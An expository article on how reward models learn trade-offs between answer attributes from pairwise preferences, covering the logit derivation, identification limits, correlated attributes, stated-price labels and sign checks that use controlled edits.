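# Do reward models trained on pairwise preferences get trade-offs between attributes right?

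## How a reward model turns choices into a score, and what a trade-off is in it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that the answers people prefer tend to score higher. They then use the score to train a language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Economics matters most here because developers usually fit a statistical model that economists have long used to study how people choose cars, routes and ways of getting to work.

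People care about several attributes of an answer at once. An attribute is any property that someone can measure, such as the answer's length or its number of factual errors. Combining attributes into a single score fixes an exchange rate between them, which is how much of one attribute offsets one unit of another and leaves the score unchanged. For example, a certain number of extra words would cancel the gain from having one fewer factual error. A reward model can get the direction of a trade-off wrong by adding points for length where everyone would rather read less. It can also get every direction right but subtract far too few points for an error, which is harder to notice.

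### From a choice to a training pair

To produce the training data, a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Labellers often also rate how strongly they prefer it. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and an eight-point scale without a tie. Even when labellers have used the eight-point scale, developers have reduced the ratings to a binary label before training the reward model, so the label is the same whether a labeller finds A slightly better or far better. Both answers may also be wrong, since the label records only which one the labeller thought was better.

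The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It scores answers written by the language model being trained, and the training algorithm then shifts that language model towards answers that score well, and so towards the reward model's exchange rates between attributes. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from where they started.

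### The logit model and the training loss

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one comes from random utility theory. Suppose answer A has a utility u(A) for the labeller, meaning how good it is by that person's lights, and that on any given occasion a random term ε(A) adds to it: a lapse of attention, a passing mood, some detail that the utility leaves out. The labeller picks A when

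u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B).

The random terms are the choice noise, the part of a choice that the two utilities do not explain. How often A wins depends on how that noise is distributed. The logit model assumes that the two terms are independent and that each follows a Gumbel distribution (the standard Type I extreme value distribution), a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Its density is exp(−ε − exp(−ε)) (Rodríguez, lecture notes), and the chance that a Gumbel term falls below a value v is exp(−exp(−v)).

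One integral does the rest. Write d for the utility difference u(A) − u(B), so that A wins when ε(B) falls below ε(A) + d. Hold ε(A) fixed at a value ε for a moment. The chance that A wins is then exp(−exp(−ε − d)), which is the same as exp(−t · exp(−d)) if t stands for exp(−ε). Now average over every value that ε(A) can take, weighting each by its density. Changing the variable from ε to t turns the density into exp(−t), and the average becomes

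P(A chosen) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t · (1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

This is the logistic curve, usually written σ(d). Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the utility difference. A wins half the time when the utilities are equal, 73% of the time when its utility is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Statisticians call a curve that turns a utility difference into a choice probability a link function. Other noise distributions give other link functions. Gaussian noise, for example, leads to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out. The Gumbel assumption is attractive largely because it yields a short formula, which is a good reason to start with it but not evidence about how labellers choose.

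The formula is older than this derivation. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) credit the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with introducing it in 1929, in terms of the "playing strengths" of competitors. They credit Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry with formalising it in 1952, which is why it is also called the Bradley–Terry model. The economist Daniel McFadden worked out a version for choices between options with measurable attributes, and gave an early statement of it in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). According to Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, McFadden used such models to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it existed.

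A tennis player plays many matches, so a statistician can estimate a separate strength for each player. In reward modelling, most answers to most prompts appear in only one or a few comparisons, so developers instead use one function r of the prompt and the answer for all comparisons. This function can also score answers that nobody has compared. It can generalise to new answers only through what they have in common with old ones, which is how attributes and the trade-offs between them enter the score.

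Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and developers minimise its average over all pairs. Machine-learning researchers know this as a cross-entropy loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it, for readers who know the older field, as maximum likelihood for a binary logit. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the gap enters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The size of the gaps has no meaning apart from the amount of choice noise either, since binary choices identify only the reward gap divided by the scale of the noise, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*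 (2026) shows.

Another property of the loss helps explain where odd trade-offs come from. If the score is a weighted sum of attributes, then at the minimum of the loss, the average gap in each attribute between chosen and rejected answers equals the average gap that the fitted probabilities predict. If chosen answers are 30 words longer on average, the fitted model predicts a 30-word gap, whatever the labellers' reasons were. If the longer answers also tend to cover more of the question, but coverage is not one of the attributes, the weight on length will absorb part of the effect of coverage. A neural network is not given a list of attributes, but its last layer is normally a weighted sum of features computed by the earlier layers, and the same condition holds for those features at an exact minimum.

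### Marginal effects and exchange rates

The marginal effect of an attribute is the change in the score when that attribute rises by one unit and everything else stays as it was. For a linear score

s = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …,

where each z is the amount of an attribute and each β its coefficient, the marginal effect of z₁ is simply β₁. To find the exchange rate, raise z₁ by one unit and ask how far z₂ must move to bring the score back to where it was. The answer is −β₁/β₂. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. When one of the two attributes is money, they call it willingness to pay, which the New York University lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* describe as generally a ratio of coefficients. If a minute of travel takes 0.05 off a commuter's utility and a dollar of fare takes off 0.25, a minute is worth 20 cents to that commuter.

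For a score that is not linear, partial derivatives replace the coefficients:

exchange rate = −(∂s/∂z₁) / (∂s/∂z₂).

The rate can now differ from one answer to the next. Suppose one factual error lowers the score by 1 point, and length lowers it by 0.01 times the square of the length in hundreds of words, so each extra word lowers the score more than the last. At 500 words, one error equals 1,000 extra words. At 2,000 words, it equals 250. These are local rates, accurate only for small changes in length. If an answer has one error fewer than a 500-word original, the two tie when it is about 620 words longer, not 1,000. That tie is the indifference point, the amount of one attribute at which two answers score equally (or at which people choose them equally often). For attributes that come in whole units, like errors, the indifference point is usually safer to report than the local rate.

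Looking back in Access Magazine, McFadden described a similar starting point for his own work. In his account, the attributes of the options determine when people switch from one to another, and the reasoning behind textbook indifference curves then also applies to choice probabilities.

One exchange rate need not suit every prompt. A reader who asks for the name of a capital city will value an extra 100 words differently from one who asks for the city's history. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes human preference as a set of quality dimensions, including accuracy, coherence and length, whose weights depend on the prompt and on the two answers being compared. On that view, a reward model with a fixed exchange rate would have the wrong rate for some comparisons. A claim about "the" exchange rate of a reward model then refers to an average or to a stated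 type of prompt.

### Four scores and two answers

Let e be the number of factual errors in an answer and L its length in hundreds of words. A designer wants accurate answers and mildly dislikes padding, so the intended score is −1.0e − 0.1L. One error lowers this score as much as 1,000 extra words. Suppose there are three reward models, each of which reduces to a simple formula in e and L. Answer A has no errors and is 700 words long. Answer B has one error and is 300 words long.

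| Score | Formula | Change in length that offsets one extra error | A | B | Chance of choosing A under the logit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | −1.0e − 0.1L | 1,000 words fewer | −0.7 | −1.3 | 65% |
| Fit 1 | −0.5e + 0.2L | 250 words more | 1.4 | 0.1 | 79% |
| Fit 2 | −0.4e − 0.2L | 200 words fewer | −1.4 | −1.0 | 40% |
| Fit 3 | −2e − 0.2L | 1,000 words fewer | −1.4 | −2.6 | 77% |

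Fit 1 has the wrong sign on length, so it would fail a sign check, which tests whether the score moves in the right direction when one attribute changes and the rest stay fixed. Yet it puts A above B, as the intended score does, and by a wider margin, mostly because A is longer. Fit 2 would pass a sign check on both attributes, since errors and length both lower the score. But it penalizes 200 extra words as much as one error, so it ranks B, which contains the error, above A, which is 400 words longer. Catching this requires a ratio check, which tests whether the exchange rate between attributes matches a stated standard. Fit 3 has both coefficients twice as large as intended, so its predicted choices are more lopsided, but it ranks every pair exactly as the intended score does.

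The usual test of a reward model could miss the fault in fit 2. Developers set aside some preference pairs and measure held-out accuracy, the share of those pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. If the labels follow the intended score exactly, fit 2 misranks only the pairs in which the answer with fewer errors is longer by between 200 and 1,000 words for each error it avoids. If 4 pairs in 100 are like this, fit 2 is 96% accurate. The test is more likely to reveal the fault in fit 1, at least if many pairs have two answers with the same number of errors, because fit 1 gets all of those pairs wrong unless the answers are also the same length.

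*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around pairs of answers in which correctness and style can conflict. The language model GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, then rewrote every answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the "Easy" comparisons the right answer has the richer style, in the "Normal" ones the styles match, and in the "Hard" ones the wrong answer has the richer style. Among the chat questions, the concise right answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the detailed wrong answers in plain text average 406.

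One of their examples comes close to giving an exchange rate between correctness and length. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a seven-word closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised it to 4.66. The error therefore lowered the score by 0.01 and the seven words raised it by 0.19, so, taken at face value, less than one extra word makes up for the mistake. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example with scores rounded to two decimals, and the closing phrase adds a remark as well as length. Still, the score fell when the error was introduced, so the model would have passed a test that checked only whether errors lower the score.

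A larger and more recent measurement shows how an overall score can hide this. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference, and tested it on RM-Bench before trying to correct it. It was right on 87.6% of the Easy comparisons, 70.6% of the Normal ones and 42.4% of the Hard ones. It scored 66.9% overall, and 77.4% on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. Neither of these scores reveals that the model does worse than chance on the Hard comparisons, where style and correctness conflict. But the Hard figure combines the effects of length and formatting, and the concise versions are summaries, which lose some content along with the words. It also doesn't measure how many extra words offset one error in the model's score.

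### Correct by whose standard?

Fit 2 is wrong by the designer's standard, but someone could defend it. If the people who labelled the pairs really would accept one more error to make a response 200 words shorter, then fit 2 has their trade-off right, and the intended score is off by a factor of five.

Even this standard is ambiguous, because labellers can only react to errors they notice. If labellers agreed with the designer that an error is worth 1,000 words but noticed only one error in five, their choices would look roughly like those of people who think an error is worth 200 words. Whether fit 2 matches their trade-off then depends on whether that means the trade-off they hold or the one they act on.

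The population's average trade-off is a separate standard, since the labellers may be a poor sample of the people who will use the language model. It also depends on how the average is taken. Suppose one person has the utility −1.0e − 0.1L and another has −1.0e − 0.5L. For the first, one error is as bad as 1,000 extra words, and for the second, 200. The average of those two figures is 600 words, but averaging the coefficients first gives about 333. Developers of reward models seldom address this choice explicitly. In the standard set-up, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) formalises it, each annotator has a separate utility and separate Gumbel noise, and developers fit one score to everybody's choices. Koyejo notes that most machine-learning applications pool people in this way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the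 result can behave like a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for adding up the interests of different people.

Designers write instructions to try to bring labellers' choices closer to what the designers intend. Lambert describes intricate documents, agreed between the buyer of the data and its supplier, that set out priorities and corner cases. But he also observes that people tend not to think of writing criteria for habits such as preferring long or heavily formatted answers. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

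How to interpret the 42.4% above depends on the choice of standard. RM-Bench applies a strict version of a designer's standard, under which no amount of length or formatting makes up for an error. Wang and colleagues point out that surface cues do predict which answer was chosen in their training data. Their reward model failed on the Hard comparisons partly because it had learned this real pattern.

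## What pairwise choices can and cannot reveal about trade-offs

The training choices may not contain enough information for a reward model to meet the standard chosen for it. Two different utility functions can imply exactly the same choices, and then no number of extra labels will distinguish them. Econometricians call this a problem of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains identification as the question of whether data can separate the true model from rivals that would have produced the same observations. Exchange rates within a single prompt are identifiable under fairly mild conditions, but exchange rates across prompts are not identifiable without a further assumption about choice noise.

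### What cancels and what survives

Adding the same constant to every score does not change any choice probability. The constant can even differ between prompts, because labellers compare answers to the same prompt. For example, every answer to a question about tax law could gain 3 points while all other scores stayed the same. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states more generally that adding any function of the prompt to the score leaves the likelihood of the choices unchanged. The difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is identifiable, but a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first answer is better. Choices also cannot reveal how much the score depends on anything that both answers in a pair always share.

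The prompt still matters if it changes how much an attribute counts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which is more desirable in a summary than in creative writing. Unlike a constant added to the reward of every summary, this effect does not cancel when two summaries of different lengths are compared, because it changes their rewards by different amounts.

The overall size of the coefficients is also out of reach. Multiply both Gumbel noise terms by a positive number k, so that a larger k means noisier choices. The labeller now picks A when

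u(A) + k·ε(A) > u(B) + k·ε(B).

Dividing both sides by k gives the original rule with utilities u/k, so the chance of choosing A is σ((u(A) − u(B))/k). A labeller with the utility −1.0e − 0.1L and k = 1 therefore chooses A exactly as often as one with −2.0e − 0.2L and k = 2. Developers set k to 1 by convention, so they estimate each of the labeller's coefficients divided by the labeller's true k.

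Dividing coefficients by k, which is positive, doesn't change their signs, and k cancels from any ratio, since (β₁/k)/(β₂/k) = β₁/β₂. Tests should therefore use signs and ratios rather than the raw penalty for an error. If one reward model subtracts 2 points per error and another subtracts 1, the only difference may be that the first model's labellers were more consistent.

Pairwise choices can reveal exchange rates between attributes within a prompt even if they contain no information about strength of preference. Replacing the score with any increasing function g of it multiplies both partial derivatives in the exchange rate by the same factor g′, which cancels. The rate therefore depends only on how the labeller orders the answers. A perfectly consistent labeller would reveal it through inequalities. For example, choosing an answer with one fewer error and 400 extra words shows that the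 error outweighs 400 words, and rejecting the same correction at 1,200 extra words shows that it does not outweigh 1,200.

### Attributes that move together

Those inequalities require pairs in which the more accurate answer is also longer if the labeller dislikes length, or shorter if the labeller likes it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the general requirement latent positivity, which means that every combination of the attributes must have some chance of appearing in the data. When two attributes always move together, nobody can separate their effects. When they nearly always do, separating them is possible in principle but takes a great deal of data in practice.

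Suppose a developer has n = 10,000 pairs and measures the gaps in quality and length within each pair, in standard deviations. Let ρ be the correlation between the two gaps. The true coefficients are 0.3 for quality and 0.1 for length, so their sum is 0.4 and their ratio is 3. If most choice probabilities are close to one half, the variance of the estimated sum is about 8/(n(1 + ρ)) and the variance of the estimated difference is about 8/(n(1 − ρ)).

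| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the sum | Standard error of the difference | 95% range for the ratio (true value 3) | Pairs in which the better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 2.1 to 5.0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 1.8 to 6.5 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.089 | 1.1 to 38 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.283 | above 0.06, or below −3.2 | 5% |

The ranges assume that the estimates equal the true values. As the correlation rises, the estimate of the sum becomes slightly more precise, while the estimate of the ratio becomes much less precise. At a correlation of 0.99, the developer knows that the coefficients of quality and length add up to about 0.4, but cannot tell which attribute matters more or whether the coefficient of length is positive. Estimating the difference between the coefficients as precisely as with uncorrelated attributes would take a million pairs.

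The last column comes from a formula that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive for normally distributed gaps, which gives the share of pairs where the two attributes favor different answers as ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. In the other pairs, one answer is both better and longer, so any two positive coefficients rank it first. A reward model can therefore get the ratio of the coefficients badly wrong and still do well on held-out pairs with the same correlation.

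They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each answer has ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and labelled pairs accordingly. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs that varied in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between the two answers correlated with the gap in instruction-following. They trained the reward models on only the texts and labels. On new pairs with the training correlation, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where one answer was rated higher for truthfulness and the other for following instructions, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Some of that fall may have occurred because the models failed to distinguish the two attributes in the text, rather than because they weighted them wrongly.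 Either way, the usual test on held-out pairs with the training correlation would have missed most of it. The problem isn't confined to artificial datasets, since the correlation between the two ratings across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

### Chains of comparisons

Recovering scores also requires a chain of comparisons connecting the answers. If labellers compare A with B and B with C, the two score gaps add up to the gap between A and C. If they compare only A with B and C with D, adding 10 points to both C and D changes no choice probability, so the gap between A and C could be anything. A reward model connects comparisons through attributes the answers share rather than through particular answers. A developer can learn little about 2,000-word answers from pairs of 100- to 300-word answers unless the relationship between length and score continues in the same form up to 2,000 words.

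In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure this with a number they call connectivity. Two candidate score functions can disagree about the score gaps in the training pairs and about the score gaps in the answers to be scored. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the first disagreement to the second. A value near zero means that two score functions could look almost identical on the training pairs and differ widely on the answers to be scored. When each answer has its own separate score, connectivity is zero exactly when no chain of comparisons links some group of answers to the rest. When the score is a weighted sum of attributes, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix comparing how attribute gaps vary in training with how they vary in use.

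In the quality-and-length example, that eigenvalue is 1 − ρ if the two attributes vary independently in the answers to be scored, so a correlation of 0.99 in training gives a connectivity of 0.01. If the answers to be scored have the same 0.99 correlation, connectivity is 1, so the same training pairs can be adequate for scoring these answers but nearly useless for scoring answers in which quality and length vary independently.

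Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that depends on connectivity and on the margin, the gap in true score between two answers. A pair with a large margin is easy to rank even when the scores are poorly estimated. If the logit model holds and the network can represent the true score, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a margin above some threshold m, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(m² × connectivity). The penalty shrinks as the training set grows.

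They also measured both quantities on real data. They trained four linear reward models on fixed features from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested all four on UltraFeedback answers.

| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
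| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues note that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers more general requests. They read the table as evidence that a good reward model needs both a large margin and good connectivity. The table fits that reading only loosely. It covers four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite being lower on both measures. The margins come from fitted scores, so a larger margin may mean that the labels were more consistent. The test labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

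They also show that when the logit model is false, training on unlimited data finds the logit probabilities closest to the true ones. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they appear. Changing which pairs labellers see can therefore change the fitted exchange rate, even if every labeller keeps choosing the same way.

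The source of the answers can matter just as much. Suppose a developer draws preferred answers from one process and rejected answers from another, independently for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues show that the logit model then fits exactly, with a score equal to the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the first process and its probability under the second. If preferred answers average 400 words and rejected ones 300, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, and the two processes differ in nothing else, the score rises by 0.01 per word, even if no one liked the extra words. Pukdee and colleagues add that the logit model may be wrong for pairs in which someone made the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, though by their theorem such pairs can still have logit choice probabilities.

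### When users judge answers to their own prompts

Even well-spread, well-connected data can give the wrong exchange rate if the labellers who see one kind of answer differ from those who see another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar model the prompt and its two answers as a treatment given to a labeller, like a drug in a trial. Interpreting the choices causally then requires unconfoundedness, which means that the comparison a labeller sees must be unrelated to how that labeller would choose.

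Users who write their own prompts easily violate this assumption. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions. It would then apply the experts' trade-off between precision and plain language to a worried patient who asks the same question.

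They measured the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which one set of prompts is judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They used a version that fills in the missing judgements with synthetic labels, so they could vary how often a labeller's objective matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, three different reward models did well on matching test cases but scored just below 55% on mismatched ones, where guessing would give 50%. All three improved as the training data included more mismatches. Separate outputs for the two objectives helped, and so did a penalty on features from which a second network could predict the objective, especially when the confounding was strong. These remedies relied on knowing the labeller's objective for every training example, which developers seldom do. Assigning prompts to labellers at random removes the confounding without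 that knowledge, although the labellers may still differ in what they want.

### Trade-offs across prompts

Training a language model also involves trade-offs that labellers never face. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during training with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinal labels, which record only which answer is better, cannot determine which prompts to sacrifice for gains on others.

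Their theorem assumes that a developer has a single preference ordering over whole language models. The ordering is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence, meaning that mixing two models with the same third one does not reverse the preference between them. These conditions imply that the developer ranks models by adding up the expected utility of their answers over all prompts. The theorem also assumes that the labels are noise-free and ordinal. Under these assumptions, no algorithm that uses only such labels can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every possible set of available models.

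Pairwise labels record which response a developer prefers but not by how much, so they can't always determine which model is better for that developer. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 corrects a factual error on the first, and model 2 has better style on the second. One developer values the correction at 10 and the style at 1, so model 1 is better by 9. Another developer has the reverse values, so model 2 is better by 9. Both prefer the corrected answer on the first prompt and the more stylish answer on the second, so they produce identical labels. An algorithm given only these labels must choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be the wrong choice for one of them.

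This is compatible with the earlier result that ordinal choices can reveal an exchange rate within a prompt, where a labeller can choose between a correction and better style. No pair in an ordinary dataset offers a correction on one prompt against better style on another. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions rank all models identically only if you can turn one into the other by multiplying it by the same positive constant for every prompt, then adding a constant that may differ by prompt. Noise-free ordinal labels are consistent with a different multiplier for each prompt.

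The logit model infers the missing multiplier from noise in people's choices. If the noise is equally large in every comparison, a correction that wins 95% of the time has a larger utility gap than a change of style that wins 60% of the time. The theorem then no longer applies, because choice frequencies contain information about the strength of preferences. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the logit model treats the two improvements as about equally important. They also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. This second argument is weaker, since a reward model can pool similar pairs to estimate how often a kind of improvement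 wins.

Another way to compare the value of two improvements is to measure both against a shared attribute, such as length. If each 100 extra words reduce utility by the same amount on every prompt, and labellers would accept 1,000 extra words for the correction but only 50 for the better style, then the correction is worth 20 times as much. Length is an unreliable unit for this because its value varies from prompt to prompt; Whitfill and Slocum use money instead.

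### What 25,000 prices changed

Five labellers stated the most they would pay to get the better of two answers, in more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Some judgements used a reference improvement instead of dollars as the unit. The labellers said informally that each item took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. On a small shared set, agreement between them was about 67%. Training on the prices changes the usual method only slightly, replacing the logistic loss with (score gap − stated price)².

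The distribution of prices has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum present as evidence against the logit model. This is a weak test because the model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in a given comparison, and is compatible with almost any spread of utility gaps across pairs.

The most direct evidence that prices help comes from an experiment with two language models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on prices favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results, so the gap may be somewhat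 overstated.

In a full training run with the human prices, the gains were smaller and more mixed. The model produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time with prices and 51.1% without. Weighting each case by its price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the cases into improvements of substance and of style. Prices raised the success rate on substance from 44.8% to 47.2% and lowered it on style from 66.7% to 55.6%, shifting the balance toward substance as intended. The score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, barely changed (33.3% to 33.7%). The results also depended heavily on the penalty for departing from the starting model. On the unweighted measure, using prices added 15 points at the weakest penalty and nothing at the strongest.

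### Is a dollar the same for everyone?

Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, so each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility to a given labeller, however much they have or spend. If a dollar is worth λ units of utility to a labeller, they will pay up to Δu/λ dollars for an improvement worth Δu units. Suppose a correction is worth 1 unit to each of two labellers, but a dollar is worth 0.5 units to one and 0.1 to the other, perhaps because the second is richer. They will state $2 and $10. Averaging the raw prices would give the second labeller five times the influence.

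Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by that labeller's standard deviation. If λ is constant for each person, it cancels, as the size of the noise did in a ratio of coefficients, but so does any real difference in how strongly people care about answers. The division also works only if labellers saw pairs of similar importance, and in the training data no two labellers priced the same pair. Suppose the utility gaps have a standard deviation of 2 in one labeller's pairs and 1 in another's. A correction worth 2 units to both then enters the data as 1 for the first labeller and 2 for the second.

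Dividing by a constant cannot correct prices if the value of a dollar depends on how many the labeller has already spent. Someone with $100 to spend and logarithmic utility for money would pay 100(1 − exp(−g)) dollars for an improvement worth g, which comes to $9.52 for g = 0.1 and $63.21 for g = 1. The second improvement is ten times as valuable, but its price is only 6.6 times as high. Prices would then understate the importance of serious errors relative to small gains in style, which is the trade-off they are meant to settle. The distortion is slight when the sums are tiny relative to the person's means.

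The labellers' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments, which is somewhat reassuring for ordinary goods. That finding may not apply to corrections of medical advice, because the labeller who puts a price on the correction is not the patient who would have followed the advice.

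## Checking the direction: does the score move the right way when one attribute changes?

If a developer can't tell from the training pairs whether a reward model has the right sign on an attribute, they can test the trained model by changing only that attribute in an answer and scoring the answer again. This sign check needs no new human labels, but someone has to decide beforehand which way the score should move.

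### The procedure

The developer starts by writing down whether the score should rise or fall, and for which prompts. The prediction has to be specific enough to test, such as "adding 100 words that repeat earlier content should lower the score on questions that one sentence can answer" rather than "longer is worse". It also has to state whether it reflects the labellers' preferences or the designer's, since labellers may have rewarded padding that the designer dislikes. Writing the prediction down before seeing any scores keeps the developer from justifying whichever result turns up.

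A controlled edit can introduce a factual error by changing a single word, as in the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench. Length is harder to change on its own because the extra words may repeat a point, fill space or add detail, and a reader could reasonably want the score to rise for one of these and fall for another. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, discuss the same ambiguity for helpfulness. An instruction to make an answer "more helpful" and one to make it more helpful by adding relevant information produce different edits and so measure different attributes, which means the result depends on how the instruction is worded.

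Scoring both versions of an answer gives one difference per prompt, which cancels the prompt's arbitrary constant and makes the test far more precise. Suppose scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, while the effect of the edit varies with a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the average effect is then 0.06 with 200 pairs, compared with 0.30 with 200 edited answers and 200 unedited answers to different prompts.

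A sign-flip test then shows how easily chance could have produced the average difference. If the edit has no systematic effect, a difference of +0.4 could just as easily have been −0.4. The test flips the signs of the differences at random thousands of times and counts how often the new average is at least as large as the observed one. Three pairs allow only eight patterns of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/8. It takes at least five pairs to get below 0.05.

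A model passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the expected side of zero and fails if it lies on the other side. An interval that includes zero leaves the sign unknown, and treating that as a pass would reward developers for running small tests.

The developer should also make placebo edits, in which the same person or language model rewrites the answer without changing the attribute. If a paraphrase of the same length raises the score by 0.2, a gain of 0.2 from a longer version is little evidence that the reward model favors length. The developer should then report the results separately for each type of prompt.

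### Why a correlation is not a sign check

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in an existing dataset, without editing any of them, can give a badly wrong estimate of how length affects the score. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. They demonstrate the problem by treating DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier that scores film reviews by how positive they are, as if it were a reward model. The classifier is accurate enough that length should have almost no effect on its score.

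In one experiment, researchers resampled about 9,000 reviews so that length and sentiment became more and more correlated. The datasets ranged from one in which half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one was short. A perfect classifier that gave 1 to positive reviews and 0 to negative ones would show a naive length effect of 0 in the first dataset and 1 in the last. When 75% of the positive reviews and 25% of the negative ones are long, the naive effect is 0.5. The classifier is the same throughout, so the whole change comes from the choice of reviews.

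A regression that controls for other attributes removes some of this problem. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the dialogues in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then regressed an OpenAssistant reward model's scores on those features, with a separate constant for each prompt. With the other features held constant, harmless answers scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Under an earlier version of the model, which had not been trained on HH-RLHF, they scored 0.85 points lower. The coefficient on eloquence fell from 1.40 in the earlier version to 0.81 in the later one.

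The change of sign on harmlessness is large enough to be informative, but the regression controls only for the listed features, so the coefficient on eloquence can still include the effect of an unlisted one, such as completeness. Revel and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to a sign check. They rewrote answers in a more positive tone and found that this often led the model to rank the rejected answer first.

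### Rewriting twice

Editing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so Reber and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. To vary length, they told it to make the answer longer, or shorter, and "change *nothing* else". But it nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it was changing, and it tended to tidy the formatting. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of length plus these other edits.

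The remedy is to rewrite each answer twice and compare the scores of the two rewrites. GPT-4o first shortens a long answer, then makes the short version long again. Because GPT-4o has tidied both rewrites, the difference between their scores should reflect length alone.

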